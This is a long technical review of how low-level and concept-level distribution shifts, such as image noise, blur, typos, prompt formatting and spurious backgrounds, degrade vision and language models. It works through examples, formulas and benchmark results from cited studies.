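By this test, the basic ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape, meaning the small parts of an object and their edges. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 already recognised with high confidence, so they may have been unusually easy for such networks. Even so, smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while people's accuracy barely changed.

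Texture and small edges are both fine detail, which noise and blur damage, so the explanation of corruption depends little on which side is right about texture. The two sides also seem to agree about newer training methods. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard image encoders favour texture in conflict images, but that language guidance during training shifts them markedly towards shape. This fits CLIP's near-human scores in the table.

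The image details a model depends on also vary with the subject. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images relied more on texture, and that most of their medical models lost a lot of accuracy on images without colour. A colour cast could therefore be serious for a model that analyses stained tissue, even if it hardly affects a bird classifier.

### Noise and blur by spatial frequency

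Spatial frequency describes fine detail more exactly. It measures how quickly brightness varies across an image, so a clear sky has low frequencies and the barbs of a feather have high ones. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each the image contains. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues used this to compare corruptions. If C(x) is the corrupted version of an image x, then C(x) − x is what the corruption changed. The share of that change at high frequencies is:

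‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel. It affects all frequencies equally, so it has much more high-frequency content than a natural photograph. Many kinds of blur act mainly on high frequencies, but they remove real detail rather than adding false detail as noise does. Fog and contrast changes act mostly on low frequencies.

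High frequencies matter more to models than to people. Yin's team trained and tested models on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only high frequencies. People can hardly see anything in such images, but the models classified more than 50% of them correctly. This explains much of the gap between people and models on noisy images. People barely notice when noise covers the high frequencies, but a model may have been using them to identify the object. The team also added single wave patterns to images, one frequency at a time, and found that an ordinarily trained model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

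If this account is right, training a model to ignore high frequencies should protect it from noise and blur but leave it more vulnerable to fog and low contrast. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images has this effect, as does adversarial training, which uses perturbations designed to fool the model. On the most severe contrast changes in CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. Because a model can gain robustness to some corruptions while losing it to others, an average over 15 corruptions can hide a serious weakness.

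The frequency account also fails in a case that Yin and colleagues report. They trained a model on random noise with the same amount of energy at each frequency as fog, expecting this to help with fog, but accuracy on the heaviest fog in CIFAR-10-C fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. One likely reason is that the noise matched the strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves line up, which is part of what makes fog look different from random blotches. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so no single frequency profile fits every model.

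### How a corruption misleads the later layers

Corruption can also harm a model by moving feature values out of the range its later layers learned to work with, regardless of which details the model uses. Normalisation layers can make this worse because they usually keep using the statistics recorded during training.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, compared the features that ResNet-50 computes for clean and noisy photographs. At a randomly chosen layer, the features had nearly the same mean and variance across batches of clean photographs with different content. Adding Gaussian noise to the same photographs changed both statistics much more. The stronger the noise, the less the features resembled those of the clean images.

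Suppose a model uses one feature, z, to separate waterbirds from land birds, and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, z is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is +2 for waterbirds and −2 for land birds. The model predicts "waterbird" whenever z is above 0. It errs only when a bird's z is more than two standard deviations from its class mean, toward the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time. Burns and Steinhardt use the same toy classifier.

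Now suppose a corruption halves every value and adds 1.5:

z′ = 0.5z + 1.5

Haze does something like this to pixels by reducing contrast and adding brightness. The waterbirds now have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so almost none fall below 0. The land birds have a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, so 84.1% of them are above 0. The model now predicts "waterbird" for nearly everything, and its error averaged over the two classes is therefore about 42%.

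The feature still separates the two classes as well as before. Over all birds, z had a mean of 0 and a variance of 5 (1 within the classes and 4 between them), while z′ has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. Subtracting 1.5 from z′ and multiplying by 2 restores the old mean and variance. It also recovers the original z for every bird, so the error returns to 2.3%. This correction needs only the mean and variance of the new data, not labels, but it assumes that the two classes are still equally common.

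Suppose instead that the corruption leaves the class means unchanged but adds independent noise with variance 3, which raises the variance within each class from 1 to 4. The best threshold is still 0, by symmetry, but each class mean is now only one standard deviation away from it. The error is 15.9%, and no rule that uses this feature alone can do better. Restoring the old mean and variance does not reduce the error, because it shrinks all the values towards 0 without moving any of them across it.

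Only more information would reduce the error. For example, if the camera took four photographs of the same bird, each with independent noise, averaging the four values of z would lower the noise variance to 0.75 and the error to about 6.5%.

Noise also changes how much a given value of the feature tells the model. With variance σ² within each class, Bayes' rule gives:

P(waterbird | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4z/σ²))

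At z = 1, this probability is 0.98 without the noise and 0.73 with it. A model that keeps using the old formula will still output 0.98, which is far too confident, and restoring the old variance only lowers that output to 0.96.

Strictly speaking, noise is not covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to stay the same. Viviers and colleagues apply the term to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but in the noise example the probability of the label given the feature changes. Haze changes it even more. A corrupted value of 1 comes from an original value of −1, so the probability of a waterbird at the value 1 falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The term is still reasonable for light damage to a whole photograph, such as a slightly blurred gull, because the bird's species is practically certain before and after. It becomes inaccurate once the damage leaves real doubt about the label. In practice, the term matters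 less than whether a correction can undo the change, as with haze, or the evidence is gone.

Real corruptions usually both shift the statistics of a model's activations and remove information from the image. When Benz and colleagues recomputed the statistics in ResNet-50's normalisation layers from 32 corrupted images, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to corruption. Missing information cannot explain all of the remaining loss, since people can still recognise many of these images. Some of it comes from how the model weighs its features. Mummadi's team retrained only the scale and offset of the normalisation layers on corrupted images, and robustness improved considerably. They conclude that ordinary training already produces some features that survive corruption but gives them little weight.

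### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question, and reply in words. Most learned from far larger and messier image collections than ImageNet. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because corrupted images are common in their training data.

The most detailed recent measurements come from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tested 11 open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 133 kinds and strengths of image change. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the image, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% right with clean images. Most mild corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Strong noise and heavy compression often did little harm either, but the strongest shot noise,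 which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for the Gemma model and about 5 for the Qwen models.

Changes that moved or resampled pixels did the most damage, with upsampling and elastic stretching lowering scores by up to 34 points. A mild "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Oddly, the mildest glass blur did more harm than the stronger versions. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models process images. Most of them divide an image into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector. Rearranging pixels within a patch can produce a vector unlike any from training, while changing the brightness keeps the arrangement intact. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

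Some of the results involve more than low-level shift. Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. But inverting the colours changes what a careful person would answer to a question about a car's colour, and flipping an image can do the same for questions about position. The benchmark always keeps the original answers, so it may count some reasonable responses as errors. It also compares each model's score on damaged images with its scores on clean images and with no image, but not with human scores on the same damaged images. Part of the 34-point loss may therefore come from lost information that nobody could have recovered.

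A small drop in score under corruption may only mean that the model made little use of the images. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions that models can often answer from the text alone, corruption slightly improved the average score of one Qwen model. Having the images had raised that model's score by only 7.1 points, so damaging them was unlikely to lower it much. *Response Wide Shut?* reports a related effect inside the models, where corruption harmed the final answers less than the visual features, apparently because much of the visual information never reached the answers.

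Studies of CLIP, whose image encoder many vision-language models use or resemble, support the view that the damage starts in the encoder. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its feature vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a gull". *Uniformity First* (2025) tested whether accuracy fell because these phrases did not mention the corruption, but adding a description of it did not recover the lost accuracy.

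*Mint* (2025) examined image vectors under 15 corruptions at five severities. As the corruption got worse, images became harder to tell apart, and the variance between classes fell with accuracy (correlation 0.98). *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which summarises this line of research, adds that the variance within classes shrinks too. This shrinkage doesn't show how much information is lost. In the haze example, both kinds of variance shrank and accuracy collapsed, but a simple correction could restore accuracy completely. CLIP's phrase vectors, like the fixed threshold in that example, stay where they are when the image vectors move.

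### Random corruption and adversarial perturbation

Nobody chooses fog or sensor noise with a particular model in mind. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make a specific model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the difference as one between average-case and worst-case performance. For a classifier f, the two quantities can be written like this:

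Corruption: average over c and (x, y) of 1[f(c(x)) = y]

Adversarial: average over (x, y) of min over ‖δ‖ < b of 1[f(x + δ) = y]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. In the first line, c is a corruption drawn at random according to how often it occurs. In the second, δ is the worst perturbation smaller than a limit b, chosen separately for each image.

An attack can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size, because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights w. A random perturbation of length b pushes some pixels in a harmful direction and others in a helpful one, so its effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about b‖w‖/√d. An attacker who knows the weights can push every pixel in the harmful direction and change the score by b‖w‖. A colour image of 224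 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attack is about 388 times as effective as random noise of the same length. Real networks are not linear, but the same reasoning explains why an attack can succeed with a change too faint to see, while random noise usually has to be visible to do harm.

Yin and colleagues found wave patterns that each pushed error on ImageNet above 90% when added to the images, while the content stayed recognisable. An attacker could add the same pattern to every image instead of calculating a new perturbation for each one.

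A defence against adversarial attacks may do little against common image corruptions, and vice versa. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made predictions considerably more stable under common perturbations, such as slight noise or movement, even though attackers had already learned to bypass it. Adversarial training, by contrast, made models worse at handling fog and low contrast. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker.

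An adversarial perturbation is a low-level shift under the definition used here, because a person would record the same attributes and class for the perturbed image. But it has no fixed target distribution, because an attacker can recompute the perturbation whenever the model changes, whereas the look of a foggy road doesn't depend on which model the car is using. Yin and colleagues found that the worst perturbations for an ordinarily trained model were mostly high-frequency, and that after adversarial training they became more concentrated at low frequencies.

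## How rewording, typing errors and formatting affect language models

Low-level shift happens in text too. A misspelled word or an extra blank line doesn't change what a question means, just as a slightly blurred photo of a gull still shows a gull. But a language model may answer the question differently, partly because of how text is converted into the model's input.

### Tokens and misspelled words

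Before most language models process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, and the rest of the network works only with these vectors, not with the letters. The list typically consists of the character sequences that occur most often in a large body of text, so a common word has its own token and a rare word is split into several.

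A typing error can turn a common word into a rare string that the tokenizer splits differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "doctro" typed for "doctor". The tokenizer of Llama 3.2 has a single token for "doctor", but it splits the misspelling into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model then receives the vectors of an unrelated common word and two fragments instead of the vector it learned to associate with doctors. Some fragments hardly ever occur in training. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" becomes "ass" and the rare token "sembly".

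Splitting a word into pieces also changes how a model represents it. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, compared the vector for "assignment" with its decomposition into "assign" and "ment". The cosine similarity was 0.21, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured the harm from the splitting alone by cutting correctly spelled words in unusual places. With random cuts, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average over 20 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With every word cut into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, a fairly small loss for such a drastic change, at least for the first two models. Different cuts sometimes improved performance. Grouping the digits of long numbers in threes from the right, as people do, raised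 Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

These models had all gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Models without this tuning produced garbled text, apparently because they continued the input in the same misspelled style.

A typing error can also do harm without breaking a token. Altıntaş's team trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenizers. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of them answer wrongly, although both words have their own tokens. In English, the 14 models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy to noise such as typing and scanning errors. Tokenisation explains only part of the harm. One of the models worked on raw bytes, so it had no word pieces to break. It lost the least accuracy to spelling and grammar mistakes (4%), but about the average amount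 to noise (14%).

### Checking that the meaning survived

Changing one letter in a text can reverse its meaning, as when "the patient is now breathing" becomes "the patient is not breathing", whereas slightly brightening one pixel can't change what a photograph shows. Anyone who tests a model on altered text therefore has to check that the meaning hasn't changed, and how to check depends on the kind of alteration.

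Researchers usually ask readers to check whether text with character noise (wrong, swapped or missing letters) keeps its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the text keeps all the information needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark. For the riskiest kinds, such as typing errors and the deletion of small common words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples each. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

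Formatting allows a stricter check that a change preserves meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a formal grammar of prompt formats. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and field names, so "Passage: … Answer: …" can become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". Only the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering style vary, so nobody has to read every prompt to check that its meaning is unchanged. The rule wouldn't work for a task about Python code, where spacing is part of the meaning.

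No such rule exists for paraphrase, so someone has to compare the two versions. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write paraphrases, then had both people and GPT-4o check them. The human check is important because a model that misreads a question while rewriting it may misread it again while checking.

Swapping the names or numbers in an arithmetic problem, such as changing five apples to three, is meant to change the problem's meaning, but the steps of the solution stay the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned problems into templates that compute the right answer for any permitted numbers. They confirmed that the original numbers gave the original answer, reviewed ten versions of each template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. New numbers are a concept-level shift under the definitions used here, because a careful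 reader would record different facts.

### Typing errors in translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) gave an early demonstration that errors in the input text make machine translation worse. They added errors to transcripts of talks and used existing systems to translate them into English. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

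Nematus, a system that used word pieces, scored 34.2 on clean German. Swapping two neighbouring letters inside every word of four or more letters lowered its score to 3.4. Another test used real mistakes collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. It replaced each word that had a recorded mistake, about 40% of all words, and Nematus scored 10.7. A system that worked on single characters did little better, falling from 30.0 to 5.7 with swapped letters and 12.7 with real mistakes. Both systems had trained on clean text, so the misspelled words were unfamiliar whether or not a tokenizer had split them.

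A German speaker translated a heavily scrambled sentence without trouble, while the translation systems produced nonsense, though this comparison involved only one speaker and one passage. Few real texts have an error in every word, so the scores exaggerate the harm in ordinary use. Real mistakes lowered Google Translate's score for German from 38.7 to 18.6, and spell-checking the text first raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, spell-checking lowered the score slightly.

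A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), found that adding artificial errors to the training data made a system significantly more robust to text with many natural misspellings. This supports the view that the earlier systems failed largely because they had been trained on too few errors.

### Formatting, paraphrase and the scoring method

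Sclar and colleagues tested formatting on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they sampled ten equivalent formats, kept the instructions and worked examples the same, and measured the spread:

spread = highest accuracy over the formats − lowest accuracy over the formats

The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

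Studies of paraphrased prompts found similar problems. Mizrahi and others tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test cases, and found that rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking, according to a review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Cao and others found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45.48 points lower with its worst prompts than with its best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the worst prompts are often impossible to predict.

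Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, instead of letting it write an answer. If the prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct option is", all four letters have tiny probabilities, and their ranking may be a poor guide to the answer the model would have written. Other scoring methods search the written answer for an exact phrase and reject correct answers that are worded differently. Sclar's main results used the first method, and the exact-match results showed even larger spreads.

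Hua's team tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each and compared standard automatic scoring with a language model that judged whether the answer was right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with automatic scoring and 0.5 with the judge. With the judge, the ranking of the four open models was also much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

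This is strong evidence that the largest formatting effects were measurement errors. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators also graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that the template matters little. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average hardly changed, this was true of 14% of the questions. Such changes matter to someone who asks a question once, even if they cancel out in the averages used to compare models.

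### Altered arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and ran 25 models on the resulting 50 tests. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation from the centre of the scores on the new tests, usually above it. The average drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had a fairly small effect.

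The paper also points to the variation between the 50 tests. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were over 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Chance could explain much of this. If a solver makes random slips on 15% of problems, its scores on tests of 100 questions have a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 16 points apart. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces this figure. Even so, the gaps alone are weak evidence that a model depends on familiar wording, and the drop in the average score is better evidence.

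Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined that drop in 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for the 50 versions of a question being related. Performance changed significantly in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh's team had reported, and controlling for this made the effect insignificant in four of the eight. For the small model phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model could write a program to do the calculation, so its difficulty was probably with the arithmetic rather than the structure of the problem.

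A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, especially with only 100 original questions. Still, the drop was less general than it had seemed. Most of the models moved in the same direction, but this adds little evidence of a general drop because they all faced the same original questions and the same larger numbers.

Some models may also have seen the original questions and their answers in training. Mirzadeh's team raise this possibility, and Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral than patterns learned from training data. If a model has memorised the originals, its score on them is too high, and its lower score on the altered versions is closer to its real ability. The drop is then due to the inflated original score, and the model hasn't become worse at the task.

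GSM-NoOp, a separate variant, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and substantially even for the stronger o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, often didn't help.

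Larger numbers can hardly explain a loss of 65%. The added clause also differs from a new name or number because solving the problem now requires telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem is relevant, so training would reward using them all. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this variant, and the original results describe models from 2024.

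### How much sensitivity remains

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks. Word-level changes include typing errors, deleted small words and altered spacing. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added text includes personas and emotional phrases.

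| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrase now does little harm to most of these models, which fits Hua's results, though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Padding is a serious problem mainly for the open models. Word-level changes still lower every model's score by several points, and the strongest models do not clearly withstand them better than the rest. Hua's objection doesn't settle this, because it rests on a study that varied the prompt templates and not the spelling. Memorisation might account for part of the loss, though, since the benchmarks are public and a misspelling could make a memorised question harder to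 recognise.

These are worst-case figures, and a typical typing error does less damage. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. Letting it reason in writing before answering raised its accuracy but barely made it more robust. The average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes fell from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

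Even a small average loss in performance can matter when a model gives medical advice. *The Medium is the Message*, by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, examines how clinically irrelevant details affect the treatment that language models recommend. Zewe reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that the models became less accurate when patients' messages contained typing errors or extra white space, lacked gender markers, or used uncertain, dramatic or informal language.

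Typing errors and changes in white space are clear cases of low-level shift. Tone is harder to classify, because "I think I may have fainted" is weaker evidence of fainting than "I fainted", and a doctor might reasonably respond to the two differently. Researchers can count a change in the model's advice as an error only if they know that a doctor would have given both patients the same advice.

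## Shifts in context and attributes when the classes stay the same

Noise and typing errors cause mistakes by distorting the features a model extracts from its input, but a concept-level shift can cause just as many without distorting anything. For example, a model shown a sharp photograph of a gull on grass may recognise both the waterbird's body and the grass but still answer "land bird", because its label predictor gives more weight to the grass than to the body.

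### The bird and its background

Suppose, with invented figures, that waterbirds and land birds are equally common and a model has two concept scores. The body score is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a land bird, and it is right for 90% of photographs. The background score is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it is always right. In the source, the background matches the class in 95% of photographs (waterbirds on water, land birds on land). Within each class, the background has no effect on whether the body score is right.

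Bayes' rule then gives the best way to combine the scores:

ln [P(waterbird) / P(land bird)] = 2.20 × body + 2.94 × background

Here 2.20 is ln(0.90/0.10) and 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). The model should answer "waterbird" when the total is positive. The total is a weighted sum, so an ordinary label predictor can compute it exactly. The background has the larger weight, so it determines the answer whenever the scores disagree. In the source, when the body score indicates a waterbird but the background is land, the bird is a land bird 68% of the time, because misread bodies are more common than mismatched backgrounds. Following the background gives 95% accuracy in the source, and no other use of these two scores does better.

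Now suppose that in the target both kinds of bird are equally likely to appear on water and on land. A classifier that follows the background is right only 50% of the time, while one that uses only the body is still right 90% of the time. In 45% of the target photographs, the model identifies both the body and the background correctly and still gives the wrong class.

The model was optimal for its training data and its scores are as accurate as before, so the problem is in the label predictor's weights. Setting the background weight to 0 would raise target accuracy to 90%. The concept set isn't missing anything either, since the body-only classifier has the same 10% error rate in both distributions.

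| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Body score: mean, variance | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Background score: mean, variance | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Share of "waterbird" predictions | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.72 | 0 |
| Accuracy when following the background | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy when using only the body | 90% | 90% |

The correlation comes from the averages within each class. In the source, the body score averages 0.8 among waterbirds and the background score averages 0.9, so the product of these averages is 0.72. Among land birds, both averages are negative, and their product is also 0.72. In the target, the background score averages 0 in both classes, so the correlation disappears.

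A monitor that checks each score separately or counts the predictions would miss this failure. Restoring each score's old mean and variance, which undid the haze in the earlier example, would change nothing because neither has shifted. The averages within each class do change, but measuring them requires labels. Comparing the scores with each other would reveal the shift without labels, because they agree on 86% of source photographs but only 50% of target photographs.

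This is covariate shift for the photographs but conditional shift for the label predictor, which receives only the scores. If a bird has a waterbird's body and a land background, the probability that it is a waterbird rises from 32% in the source to 90% in the target.

A slightly more accurate body score would have prevented the failure. If the score were right 96% of the time, the best source classifier would follow it instead of the background and be 96% accurate in both distributions. At 94%, the best source classifier would still follow the background and be 95% accurate in the source and 50% in the target. Real scores are graded, so the change would be less abrupt, but two models with nearly the same source accuracy can still behave very differently after a shift.

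The link between waterbirds and water is a spurious correlation in Wiles and colleagues' sense, but the source data alone do not show that it is spurious. If backgrounds still matched the class in more than 90% of target photographs, a model that relied on them would still do better than one that used only the bird's body.

### Why training can prefer the worse cue

The bird classifier follows the background because the background is the more accurate cue in the source. Models can also rely on a spurious feature when a better one is available. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* by fitting logistic regression, a common way to train a single last layer, to artificial data. One feature identified the class almost without error. Another had five times the scale but matched the class for only about 90%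 of the 1,000 training examples. The rest were noise. With enough noise features, the fitted model relied on the larger, less accurate feature and failed when that feature no longer matched the class.

The reason is that many different sets of weights can classify every training example correctly, and training tends towards the set with the smallest weights:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

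Here yᵢ is +1 or −1. A feature with values near ±1 needs a weight of about 1 to meet the condition, which adds about 1 to ‖w‖². A feature with values near ±5 needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04. Using the larger feature therefore adds much less to ‖w‖², and the model can fit the exceptions by memorising patterns in the noise, which are useless for new examples.

Whitening removes the advantage of scale by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. On the artificial data, it brought accuracy close to perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. Scaling each feature separately is not enough because the correlations remain. For example, both bird scores have variance 1, but the direction in which they agree has variance 1.72 and the direction in which they disagree has variance 0.28.

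Whitening needs no labels for the spurious feature, and Holstege and colleagues found that it improved robustness on standard benchmarks. But it would not help the bird classifier, because the background would still be the more accurate cue in the source data.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Waterbirds resembles the bird example but uses real images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of the 200-species collection that Koh's team also used and pasting them onto oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of land birds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They ran a similar test on CelebA, where a model has to tell blond hair from dark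 hair and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

The usual measure on these benchmarks is worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of class and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. With standard training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA it scored 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training data, so failures on rare groups hardly affect it. The networks classified nearly every training image correctly, including those from rare groups, so they had probably memorised the exceptions.

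Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On CelebA this made no difference at first, because a network that has memorised the rare images already has a tiny loss on them. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented perfect memorisation, and worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. The method requires a gender or background label for every training image.

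In Waterbirds, unlike in the invented example, a monitor on the background score alone would detect a change. Fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds, so only about 26% have water backgrounds, compared with 50% of the test images.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) uses ordinary photographs instead of pasted ones. It uses existing annotations to sort images from 410 classes into 12,868 sets by context, such as "cat with sink". In one test, a model learned to tell cats from dogs using 1,700 images in which most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. When the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs fell from 12% to 1%, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% to 56.2%.

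In another test, all the training images of cats included sofas or beds, and all the test images showed dogs with shelves. Accuracy was 84.4% when the training dogs appeared with cabinets or beds, but 24.0% when they appeared with boats or surfboards. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had presumably learned to associate indoor scenes with cats. Choi and colleagues, who use Waterbirds and MetaShift as examples of concept-level shift, found that predictions made through concepts can lose more accuracy than predictions made directly from features.

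### Retraining only the last layer

If the fault lies in the last layer's weights, retraining them should fix it, provided that the encoder has learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different amounts of correlation between bird and background, then measuring worst-group accuracy on normal test images and on images with a plain grey background.

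| How often the training background matched the class | Normal backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds well once the background was removed. Its features described the bird adequately, but the background features outweighed them in the last layer. All of these networks had first been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some of the bird features before training on Waterbirds. Results were similar on other datasets without this earlier training.

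Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the encoder and discards the last layer. It then uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer to a small set of labelled images in which every group is equally common. In the bird example, this would leave the weight on the bird's body at 2.20 and set the weight on the background to 0. They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are spuriously associated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of demographic groups such as women or Muslims.

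| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

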